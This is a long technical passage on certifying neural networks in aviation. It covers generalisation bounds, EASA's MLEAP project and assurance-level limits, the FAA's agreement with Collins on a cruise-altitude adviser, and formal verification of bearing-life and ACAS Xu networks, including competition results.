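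### What a generalisation bound can promise

A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a model may be on new data than on the data its developers have measured. The simplest one uses a test set held out from training. If the test set contains n samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n )

Here "true error" is the error rate over all the inputs the system could meet, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Each test picture gives an error of 0 or 1. For n independent pictures, the probability that the average error is more than ε below the true error is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this limit equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root above.

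For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing by 20,000, twice the sample size of 10,000, gives 0.00015. The square root of that is about 0.012, so the bound adds about 1.2 percentage points to the test error. A debris camera that gets 200 of 10,000 test pictures wrong has a test error of 2 per cent and, with 95 per cent confidence, a true error of at most 3.2 per cent.

| Test samples | Margin added, δ = 0.05 |
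|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 points |

Making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples. Increasing the confidence takes far fewer extra samples. With 10,000 samples, cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the margin only from 1.2 to 1.9 points.

Hoeffding's bound works for any network, however large or opaque, and for any error score between 0 and 1, including scores based on how well two boxes overlap. For right-or-wrong answers, though, the binomial calculation behind TÜV AUSTRIA's test gives a tighter limit from the same data. With 200 errors in 10,000 answers, the limit is about 2.2 per cent instead of 3.2. The difference is greatest for very good systems, so an applicant with a nearly perfect network is better off using the binomial calculation. With no errors in 10,000 answers, Hoeffding's limit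 on the true error is 1.2 per cent, while the binomial limit is 0.03 per cent.

Like TÜV AUSTRIA's test, both calculations need fresh, independent samples, and both limit only an average over the ODD. An error rate per picture is also different from a failure rate per hour. A camera system that processed one picture a second and got 3.2 per cent of them wrong would make about 115 errors an hour. Combining several pictures would remove some of these errors, but pictures taken a second apart tend to share faults.

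### Why bounds based on complexity are too loose

Together, LM-04 and LM-14 suggest that EASA wants applicants to establish a bound before the final test and then use the test to confirm it. If an applicant computed the bound from the test set, checking it on the same set would prove nothing. The applicant could instead use two separate held-out sets, one for each objective. The applicant could also derive the bound from the training data and the model's complexity, without held-out data. This would be attractive where data are scarce, but it usually fails for deep networks.

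A small change to the held-out bound shows why. Suppose the developers train 100 networks, test them all on the same 10,000 pictures and submit the one that scores best. Its score may be partly luck, so the bound must hold for all 100 networks at once. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ) and raises the margin from 1.2 to about 1.9 points, which is still tolerable.

Training is also a choice, but among far more candidates. A modest network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, and training picks one that does well on the training pictures. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With 10,000 training pictures, the margin is the square root of 22 million divided by 20,000, or about 33. This guarantees only that the true error is no more than 3,300 percentage points above the training error. Researchers call such a bound vacuous,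 because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take more than a billion training pictures.

Counting possible settings is crude, and theorists have better measures. The best known, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of samples that a type of model can label in every possible way. But large networks also score very high on this measure. They can even learn randomly assigned labels with no training errors, and then have no ability to predict new labels. Any bound that covers every network of that size has to allow for one that learned random labels, even if the network under examination learned something sensible.

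Other bounds look at the network that training produced, for example at the size of its weights. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues warn in *MLEAP* that some of these "norm-based" measures, though they sound more promising, correlate negatively with generalisation, meaning that networks with better scores tend to do worse on new data. An applicant who used such a measure to choose between two networks would tend to pick the worse one, and would be better off with no bound.

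For now, the most dependable way to provide a required quantified guarantee is to use a large, fresh test set. This resolves the statistical question, but it means abandoning the hope that theory could spare applicants from collecting that data.

### MLEAP's search for usable methods

EASA knew that many of its objectives lacked methods for meeting them, and commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to look for such methods. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with 1.475 million euros of EU funding. According to the MLEAP consortium, the project's purpose was to identify "concrete means of compliance" with the main learning assurance objectives. The French testing laboratory LNE studied data, the consultancy Airbus Protect studied generalisation, and the software company Numalis studied robustness.

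They first tried methods on simple public collections, such as pictures of handwritten digits, to check that the methods worked as intended. They then moved to larger data sets and finally to three aviation systems:

| System | Task | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text for air traffic control | Transcribe controllers' spoken instructions | 10% word error rate, despite noise, accents and fast speech |
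| Visual inspection | Find dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft | 95% accuracy |
| ACAS Xu | Tell a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft | Reproduce the existing lookup tables completely |

The targets deserve as much scrutiny as the methods. A word error rate of 10 per cent means roughly one mistake for every ten words spoken. If the mistakes were independent, only about 35 per cent of ten-word instructions would be transcribed without error. The measure also gives a wrong altitude the same weight as a missing "please". Such a target may be adequate for a tool that helps people monitor radio traffic, but hardly for one that passes instructions to a pilot.

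The consortium's slides give inconsistent targets for the inspection system: more than 95 per cent accuracy in one place, and about 90 per cent in another, with a focus on true positives, meaning damage that the system correctly finds. These could be two different metrics, but an applicant would have to decide which one applied before testing. Accuracy was a poor metric for the bracket camera, and it would be a poor one here too if most pictures showed undamaged metal.

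The speech system had to handle French and Chinese accents. The consortium had 150 hours of Airbus's own recordings, which contained both, and four public collections totalling about 34 hours, none of which it lists as containing Chinese accents. So an outside laboratory would need access to Airbus's data to repeat that part of the work. EASA itself arranged access to the detailed models and data.

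The team identified more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data, and used them to sort over 80 references. From these they built a grid to help applicants choose a method. The methods they tried gave useful information about tables and pictures, but not about speech, which they had converted into lists of numbers for analysis.

None of the methods measured completeness or representativeness directly. They also could not isolate even a subset of the influencing factors, so an applicant could not tell from a poor result what to fix. Belkacem and colleagues call the methods "fuzzy" in what they reveal and say that interpreting them requires rigorous expert analysis. They also found that no single method was enough. They advise developers to use the ODD to decide in advance what data to collect, then use the trained model's mistakes to find what is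 missing.

This is good advice for developers but awkward for certification. If developers use a model's mistakes to decide what new data to collect, they need a separate, untouched set to judge the result, or they will repeat the leakage that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors found. Where the methods require expert judgement, two experts could reach different verdicts on the same data.

The team updated a classification of generalisation bounds from EASA's earlier work with the company Daedalean. It also listed common mistakes, such as unsuitable data splits and overly complex models. Avoiding these mistakes makes good generalisation more likely, but it does not provide the quantified guarantee that LM-04 requires.

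ACAS Xu avoids much of the problem because its networks imitate existing tables. Engineers can compare a network with every table entry and count the disagreements, so they do not need to estimate an error rate from a sample. They still have to check how the network behaves between entries, and formal methods can help with that. Few other aviation tasks have a complete list of correct answers to check against.

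Belkacem and colleagues describe their work on data as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not commit EASA to anything. An applicant who uses one of its methods still has to convince the agency. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that there are still no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

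### Why the strictest assurance levels are closed

Because these methods are still immature, EASA restricts where applicants may use machine learning. An aircraft component's assurance level depends on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A is for failures that could destroy the aircraft, level B for hazardous ones, level C for major ones and level D for minor ones. In Issue 02, EASA does not allow components trained on labelled examples at levels A and B. It initially limits components trained on unlabelled data to level D, because the means of compliance for them are even less mature. EASA cites the generalisation bounds of LM-04 as an example of this immaturity.

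In conventional design, engineers can sometimes give a component a lower level because an independent component would catch its failure. EASA's paper does not allow this inside the machine-learning part. A manufacturer therefore cannot get around the limits by putting a conventional backup behind a network that would otherwise need level B and declaring the network level C.

EASA says it has closed the upper levels because there is little operational experience with the guidance and some of the anticipated means of compliance for the most critical uses do not exist yet. It says it will revisit the limits once it has more experience. According to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, NPA 2025-07 also initially limits how critical an AI system may be, and it does not allow safety-related systems to continue learning in service. Developers must retrain them offline and introduce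 each new version through a controlled change.

Waiting for experience is a reasonable response to the first reason. If several networks at levels C and D fail in service in ways their developers' evidence did not predict, EASA will learn which objectives are missing or too weak, and the harm should be limited. Aviation has never certified complex software by measuring its failure rate alone. It relies heavily on a disciplined process, and only experience in service can show whether the new process works.

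But experience does much less to address the second reason. Years of reliable service from a debris camera would not produce a tighter generalisation bound, and would provide little evidence about a different network that reads different data. A record at level C also cannot show that a network is good enough for level A, where the acceptable failure rate is far lower. Allowing networks at the upper levels would take new methods, or system designs that remain safe when the network is wrong. EASA's framework already has a place for such designs, in the part that deals with the risk that remains when nobody can fully open the "black box".

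The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI to meet the same certification standards as any other system. It told Halldale that black boxes whose workings nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for systems on board aircraft, in air traffic control or in maintenance. On that view, an opaque network would be unacceptable even with a low assurance level or a good service record. EASA asks developers to open the black box "as much as practicable", which could allow networks that the association would reject.

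The policy also relies on experience from approved systems. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 system to be approved before 2035. If that is right, most of the experience over the next decade will come from systems that only advise people. A person who catches the network's mistakes makes these systems safer, but also makes it harder to tell from their record how the network would perform alone.

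## A cruise-altitude adviser: means of compliance agreed for one product

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees means of compliance with individual companies, starting with uses where a mistake does little harm, whereas EASA began by writing objectives for all neural networks. One early example of the FAA's approach is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that suggests the best altitude to pilots.

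### A small network in place of a long calculation

An airliner's best cruising altitude usually rises during a flight as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter, though wind and temperature may favour a different level. A conventional algorithm can calculate this altitude but needs a lot of computing, so Collins trained a compact neural network to do it instead. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the function has assurance level D because it only makes recommendations, which the pilot can ignore.

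The network gave pilots no new capability. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the goal was "to test the certification path itself", which took over a year of direct work with the FAA. Ford adds that Collins freezes such models after training, so the same input always gives the same output. The FAA calls this "learned AI" and distinguishes it from "learning AI", which keeps changing in service and is still a research topic for the agency. Freezing the network ensures that the version Collins tested is the one that flies, but if that version recommends a poor altitude for some combination of weight and wind, it will do so every time that combination occurs.

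### What the issue paper settled

The FAA's existing rules require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, the FAA expects these rules to be adequate for learned AI. But applicants lack an accepted way to show that a neural network meets them. They work one out with the FAA in an issue paper, which records a novel question about one project, both sides' positions and the conclusion they reach.

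Collins began with a white paper describing the network's design and ODD, its training data and procedure, including the tools and settings, and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed how such evidence could satisfy the regulations. The approved issue paper, under project number SP06883WI-Q, applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say that the network received no relief from the usual requirements on the grounds that it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

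Little else is public. Their account gives no list of inputs, number of test cases, error rate or pass mark, so an outsider can tell what kinds of evidence the FAA accepted but not its amount or quality. An issue paper settles only how a company will show compliance, not whether the product complies. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans reports that the function has entered service.

The next applicant will therefore learn little from this one unless the FAA generalises the result. The roadmap scheduled "certification position papers" for early 2026, which would turn several issue papers on similar uses into stable policy. Congress is also interested in the process, though mainly because of electric air taxis. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would make the FAA publish a plan for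 improving the process.

### Six properties of the finished model

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six properties of a trained model that determine whether it can reliably do its job. It expects each applicant to set requirements based on these properties and then show that the deployed system meets them. Collins has not published its tests, so the evidence in the last column is only illustrative.

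| Property | What the FAA means | Possible evidence for the altitude adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Difference in feet between the network's altitude and the one in the data |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Plots of the advice across the ODD, and trials with impossible weights or temperatures |
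| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Average difference on recorded flights that played no part in training |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative assessment of how good the output is | An upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, on how often the advice is badly wrong |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Change in the advice when the recorded weight is wrong by 1 per cent |
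| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Share of the possible combinations of weight, temperature and wind that appear in the data |

Most of this is unusually easy to measure here, because the original algorithm can supply an answer for any conditions. If the network is never off by more than 1,000 feet in 3,000 random cases, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that such errors occur in fewer than about 1 case in 1,000. Three million cases without such an error would lower the limit to about 1 in a million, and would take only more computer time. The tester must still draw cases in the proportions in which they occur on real flights. A network that copies a mistake in the original algorithm will also pass the test.

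To measure precision, the applicant has to decide whether to compare the network's raw output or the altitude shown to the pilot, which is rounded because aircraft normally cruise at whole thousands of feet. If the best altitude is 36,400 feet and the network gives 36,600, the raw error is only 200 feet, but the pilot sees 37,000 instead of 36,000. Extra fuel burned might be a better measure than either, since an aircraft may burn almost the same amount at two neighbouring levels. It is also useful to compare precision with expected error, because a network that is off by 50 feet on its training data and 300 feet on new flights has not generalised well.

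High sensitivity is sometimes correct. Near the boundary between two cruise levels, for example, a slightly lighter aircraft should get different advice. The tester should therefore compare the change in the network's advice with the change in the original algorithm's. These tests cover only the inputs that someone tries, but a formal proof can cover a whole region of inputs.

The tester could check data completeness mostly by counting. If the network had five inputs and the tester divided each into ten bands, there would be 100,000 combinations. The tester could list the combinations with no data, remove those that cannot occur in flight and run the original algorithm to fill in the rest. Filling the gaps is not quite enough, because too much data from one part of the domain can shift the model, as Pham (2025), who works on AI in the FAA's office of senior technical experts, warns in *Taxonomy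 of Machine Learning, and its Role in Developing AI Systems*.

The FAA calls an output "unintended" only if the input lies outside the ODD. Engineers often use "unintended behaviour" more broadly, for anything a system does that nobody asked for. Under the FAA's definition, very bad advice for an ordinary weight and temperature would count as intended behaviour with a large error, and the applicant would have to detect it through the other measurements.

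### Judging the process or the product

A disagreement over the first joint standard for machine learning in aviation centres on the broader meaning. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, is writing the standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues hope that both authorities will accept it, as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software.

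The draft uses learning assurance and a W-shaped process, much like EASA's guidance. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the draft's scope to models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and then stay fixed, at assurance levels up to C. The scope includes aircraft and air traffic systems, but not information security or human factors.

The committee has had trouble finishing the standard. A first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, at which point the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A companion document on use cases is due in mid-2027. EASA mainly worries that the standard will come too late for its rulemaking.

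The FAA's more basic objection is that the standard emphasises how developers build a model over how the deployed model performs. Pham argues that a component's requirements come from the system around it, regardless of how the developer builds it, and that verification should not depend on how it is built either. For example, the requirement "recommend an altitude within 1,000 feet of the best one" applies equally to a formula and a network, and the same test can check both. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* similarly asks regulators to judge AI by its role in the whole system, and to set no higher safety requirements than for conventional systems with the same risk.

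Defenders of the process-based approach start from the limits of testing. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee warned in its earlier statement of concerns that conventional verification has more difficulty detecting unexpected behaviour in systems developed from data. SAE International and EUROCAE therefore present the standard's controls on requirements, data and training as a systematic way to limit such behaviour. Collins Aerospace (2023) raised the same concern in a slide, asking how anyone can show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour. Even if 3,000 tests produce no serious error, the adviser could still give one bad answer in 1,000, and the bad answers might all concern light aircraft in very cold air.

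For the altitude adviser, the FAA has the better argument. The adviser takes a few numerical inputs and each case has a reference answer, so testers can cover the domain so densely that a detailed training record would add little. For a network that reads camera pictures, testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures, so they need some other reason to trust its output on the rest. To trust the test result, an assessor also needs to know the training process, because the finished network alone does not show whether test pictures were used in training.

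### An argument instead of a checklist

The FAA has also sponsored research into an alternative called "overarching properties", which prescribes neither a development process nor a set of measurements. The applicant argues that the product has three general properties:

- *Intent* means that the written definition of the function matches what people need from it. If the definition ignored wind, the altitude adviser could satisfy it perfectly and still give bad advice.
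- *Correctness* means that the product does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity* means that anything the product does beyond its definition causes no unacceptable harm.

The FAA's roadmap calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI. Engineers can find and delete unneeded code in an ordinary program, but they cannot identify the unneeded parts of a network. For the altitude adviser, the applicant might instead argue that a separate check blocks any altitude above the aircraft's certified ceiling, and that the pilot can reject other bad advice.

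The applicant supports each property with an argument from stated premises. For correctness, the premises might be that the data cover the whole ODD, that the test cases were not used in training, that the network's errors on those cases are small enough, and that it gives the same answers on the aircraft's computer. The applicant offers evidence for each premise, and the certifier judges whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows from them.

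With overarching properties, the applicant decides what evidence to present, whereas a standard has a committee decide in advance what every applicant must show. The certifier therefore has to notice what is missing. If the applicant never states the premise that the original algorithm is right, no one may think to ask for evidence of it. The method suits products that no committee foresaw, but it demands more from the reviewers.

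Published arguments that applicants can reuse would help, and a team at GE has been writing some. The team tried an earlier version on a level D case, but found that the case's minor consequences and simple operating conditions limited what the arguments covered. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) therefore turned to a hypothetical system, assumed to be level A, that uses three cameras to help steer an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown.

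Paul and colleagues chose this system from four candidates using weighted scores. "Publishability" had a weight of 9, safety criticality 1, and the maturity of existing verification evidence 0. These weights are defensible in a study of how to structure an argument, but they make the case a weak test of whether an applicant could produce the evidence that level A would require. They call their results promising and say the approach needs further work to be robust and practical.

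### What a level D case can establish

The Collins project shows that a company and the FAA can agree on a means of compliance for a neural network without new regulations. The FAA's reviewers have now done it once, which should help later applicants. But the agreement took more than a year, even though Collins had chosen the function because it was easy.

Level D also avoids the hardest part of the problem, because it drops the checks that make little sense for a network, such as structural coverage and tracing code to detailed requirements. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* argued in 2022 that machine learning could meet the level D objectives despite its incompatibilities with traditional development. An applicant at level C would have to find a substitute for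 the checks that level D drops, and the Collins agreement need not contain one.

A network's task matters as much as its level. The FAA's roadmap distinguishes networks that replace a slow calculation from those that recognise features in an image or perceive their surroundings. Collins's evidence could be a good model for another network that replaces a calculation, even a more critical network, if the FAA set stricter limits. It would help much less with a network that finds runways in camera images, because there is no original algorithm to supply the right answers. For safety-critical systems, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

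The FAA wants to gain experience with low-risk functions before it allows riskier ones, but years of uneventful flights with the altitude adviser might teach it very little. Air traffic controllers often assign a different level, and when a pilot does follow poor advice, the flight usually just wastes some fuel, which nobody traces back to the network. Collins could learn much more by recording the inputs and recommendations on each flight and later running the original algorithm on the same inputs. That would show how often the network was wrong in service, and whether aircraft were encountering conditions that were missing from the training data.

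## Bearing-life and collision-avoidance networks: proof as evidence of robustness

Collins could test its altitude adviser on millions of cases because the original algorithm supplies the right answer to each one. But a network could still fail on an input between two tested ones. Formal verification treats the network as a mathematical formula and proves a statement about every input in a region. The proof's value as evidence depends on choosing a useful region and a useful statement.

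### What a proof establishes

The most common statement is *local robustness*, which aviation engineers often call local stability. It concerns a network f, one known input x, a distance ε, and a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the output:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i: l ≤ f(x′) ≤ u

The index i runs over the input values, such as sensor readings or pixels. Each value may change by up to ε, in any combination, and the output must stay between l and u. For a classifier, the requirement is usually that the label stays the same.

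Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, lets each reading vary by 5 per cent of its own value and combines the two output limits into one number, the largest amount by which any output in that region exceeds its upper limit or falls below its lower one. The property holds if that number is zero or less.

A verification tool can prove the property, find a counterexample or run out of time. Attack methods can find counterexamples but cannot guarantee that none exist, as *NN Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2024) points out.

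### Interval arithmetic on one neuron

The simplest way to get a proof is to push whole ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, and one ReLU unit:

h = max(0, 2a − b)

y = 3h − 1

Suppose the sensors read a = 1.0 and b = 0.5, so y is 3.5, and each reading could be off by up to 0.1. Then a lies in [0.9, 1.1] and b in [0.4, 0.6].

1. Doubling a gives a range of [1.8, 2.2].
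2. Subtracting b gives [1.2, 1.8]. The low end pairs the smallest 2a with the largest b, and the high end does the reverse.
3. Every value in that range is positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and h is also in [1.2, 1.8].
4. Multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 puts y in [2.6, 4.4].

These four steps cover infinitely many inputs. If y must stay between 2.5 and 4.5, they prove that it does. If y must not exceed 4.3, the property is false, and a = 1.1 with b = 0.4 is a counterexample, giving y = 4.4.

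In larger networks the ranges become too wide, because interval arithmetic does not account for different units sharing inputs. For example, if we add a second unit, k = max(0, a), and an output z = h − 2k, then z equals −b within these ranges, so it lies between −0.6 and −0.4. Interval arithmetic subtracts [1.8, 2.2] from [1.2, 1.8] and gets [−1.0, 0], so it cannot prove that z stays below −0.2, although this is true.

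One remedy is to split the region at a = 1.0. If a is at most 1.0, then h is at most 1.6 and 2k is at least 1.8, so z is at most −0.2. If a is at least 1.0, then h is at most 1.8 and 2k is at least 2.0, which proves that z never exceeds −0.2 in either part. Further splits would tighten this limit. The best tools combine such splitting, called branch and bound, with a method that carries expressions in a and b through the network, so that the two 2a terms cancel.

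Splitting can take a lot of computation, because each ReLU unit that might be on or off within the region can double the number of cases. But in a small region most units are definitely on or definitely off, as h was here, so the size of the region can matter as much as the size of the network.

### From engineering needs to formulas

In April 2023, EASA and Collins published the results of a joint project, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). The project used a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. According to EASA, the estimates are used for maintenance on the ground.

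Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how engineers at Collins turned requirements for the estimator into formulas. Collins also gave three versions of the network to VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list three types of property for them. The left column below gives a plain reading of the need behind each:

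| Engineering need | Property | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| A few bad readings should not change the estimate much | Robustness | 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5 to 40% |
| Signs of more wear should not lengthen the estimated life | Monotonicity | Shifts of 5 to 20% |
| Known conditions should give a plausible estimate | If-then | Given input ranges must lead to a given output range |

Suppose the network estimates that a bearing has 400 hours left, and the maintenance schedule can tolerate an error of 20 hours. The robustness property would have l = 380 and u = 420, and the accuracy of the sensors would determine ε.

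Engineers would like such a property to hold everywhere in the ODD, but proving this over the whole domain is much harder. Kirov and colleagues therefore replaced each global property with a set of local ones, each centred on a point in the test data. They checked these in two steps, using abstract interpretation and simulations that search for counterexamples. Abstract interpretation calculates guaranteed output ranges, much as interval arithmetic does.

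This replacement leaves large gaps. If an estimator had ten inputs and each local region spanned a tenth of each input's range, one region would cover a ten-billionth of the domain, and a million regions would cover at most 0.01 per cent. Real sensor readings cluster together, so the proofs would cover a larger share of the inputs that occur in practice, but nobody can tell from the proofs alone how much larger. Kirov and colleagues did not show that the replacement is sound in practice or limit the error it introduces, and left both to future work.

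A certifier could partly fill the gap with the statistics that TÜV AUSTRIA uses, counting each proof as one successful trial in an ordinary sampling test. If a tool proves the property around each of 300 fresh points drawn at random from real operation, the certifier can be 95 per cent confident that the property holds around at least 99 per cent of such points.

### Which objectives a proof could serve

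In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 of the competition's checks on the bearing networks, proving 45 and refuting 17. The rules allow at most six hours for all the checks in a benchmark, so these tools averaged less than six minutes per check, and speed is not an obstacle to verifying networks like these.

The 17 refutations are harder to interpret, because the published totals do not separate the three types of property. If 16 inputs change by 40 per cent, the bearing may be failing, and the estimate should change. A refutation at a 5 per cent change would be much more worrying.

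EASA concludes from ForMuLA that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. This fits the concept paper's objectives LM-12 (stability) and LM-13 (robustness). When it announced the report, EASA said ForMuLA had identified some formal approaches as "efficient means of compliance". But the report recommends no specific method or tool, and EASA says the tools need further development before they scale to larger models.

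Proofs of stability cannot replace tests of accuracy. A network that always predicted 400 hours would pass every robustness check, as well as every monotonicity check that did not require a strict decrease. ForMuLA also used statistical methods to assess data quality.

Collins is also looking for a proof that would serve as evidence for the generalisation objective. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a way to bound the generalisation error with mathematical certainty instead of a confidence level. Any such proof needs an assumption about how the correct output varies between the data points, because the error depends on the correct output as well as on the network.

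### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

The field's early test case was ACAS Xu, a drone collision-avoidance system whose networks approximate lookup tables. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of the two aircraft and five outputs that score the possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A property to verify might be, for example, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close ahead and approaching.

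In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties with a new tool called Reluplex. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Reluplex as the first solver of its kind designed for deep neural networks and credits it with proving all ten, but this needs some qualification. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, and the property turns out to be false in 47 of these 186 checks.

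Three tools settled all 186 checks in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. PyRAT, a French tool, proved each of the first 45 in under three seconds. As in 2025, the best tools combined branch and bound with linear expressions and ran on graphics processors. The table shows what the winner, α,β-CROWN, achieved on several kinds of network:

| Networks | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
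|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing life | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two classifiers for small photographs | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| A simplified YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

These success rates may not hold for other problems, because the people who propose the problems often remove the easy ones. The table shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The checks on VGG-16 succeeded even though it is much larger than an ACAS Xu network. Some of those checks changed only one pixel, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of speed and distance.

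Size still limits what tools can prove about realistic vision systems. The YOLO detector in the competition has a much smaller core than the original and takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be proved is also modest, requiring only that at least one box still locates the object after a small disturbance.

### From a property to a safe encounter

Even if every property had held, ACAS Xu could still fail to keep two drones apart, because each property concerns a single output from one network, while an encounter involves a sequence of outputs. The system could alternate between advising a slight left turn and a slight right turn until the drones collided, without ever advising "clear of conflict". Each output might still satisfy every property on the list.

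A proof about the whole encounter would have to account for how the aircraft respond, how the intruder moves and how wrong the sensors may be. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes a narrower gap, which is that proofs of selected properties do not show that the networks agree with the complete avoidance policy they imitate. Its "Safety Net" approach aims for that agreement.

A proof covers only the property checked, so a network can pass a valid proof and still be dangerous. Cofer reported that engineers used the tool Marabou to examine a Boeing network that plans how to avoid another aircraft. They first proved that the network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction at less than 2,750 metres. When they checked a second property, they found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

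Collins's collision-avoidance demonstration paired the network with a monitor that predicted the paths of both aircraft and could switch to a conventional backup planner. One scenario used a deliberately defective network to test this safeguard.

Cofer proposed allowing networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs at assurance levels up to A. Applicants would need to show that a network has no unintended behaviour, using proof, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. EASA's Issue 02 still excludes levels A and B. The exclusion seems reasonable for ACAS Xu, because the proofs cover the networks' behaviour but not the outcome of an encounter between aircraft.

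### Choosing the distance and the properties

A proof covers only disturbances up to the stated size, so a tool can score well on trivial ones. In the competition's set of checks on indoor robot cameras, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100. But the disturbances are tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, which is less than any real robot shakes.

The distance should therefore be based on the equipment and its surroundings. If a vibration sensor can be wrong by 10 per cent, a proof at 5 per cent is inadequate, however many test points it covers. The problem is worse for cameras, because letting every pixel vary slightly does not describe fog or rain, which change many pixels by large, related amounts. CertAInty's simulated disturbances resemble weather more closely, but the tests cover only individual pictures.

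A tool also cannot check a property that nobody has specified. The 2026 competition included 50 new monotonicity checks on ACAS Xu, which researchers had studied for nine years, and four tools refuted all 50. The organisers had not yet received a description of these properties, so it is unclear whether the failures matter for safety. But they do show that a long record of verifying one set of properties is weak evidence about other properties.

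### Rounding errors and faulty tools

Many verification methods treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. In the single-precision format that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 equals 100,000,000. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

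This caused trouble in the competition. In earlier editions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a rule slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers recalculate the output with one fixed program. If the output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

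A certifier can reduce the risk from rounding errors by asking for a margin. If the output may not exceed 4.5 and the proof gives a limit of 4.4, these errors are very unlikely to matter in a small network. A proof about the trained network doesn't carry over to a version whose weights are stored at lower precision for the aircraft's computer, so the applicant would need to repeat the proof for that version.

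The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results, including missing counterexamples, for 8 of the 13 tools. An unfinished newcomer had 955, the fourth-placed tool had 94 and the winner had 1. Vibecheck, whose makers describe it as "vibe-coded" (they had AI write the program), came second with none. An applicant should probably run at least two independent tools. It would be better still if each tool produced a proof that a separate program could check, which is the organisers' long-term goal.

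### Estimating the failure rate by sampling

Many systems are too large to verify, and the certifier may not have access to their weights. For these cases, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a sampling method that needs only the network's outputs. The paper also says that exact methods become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, but the VGG-16 results contradict this as a general rule.

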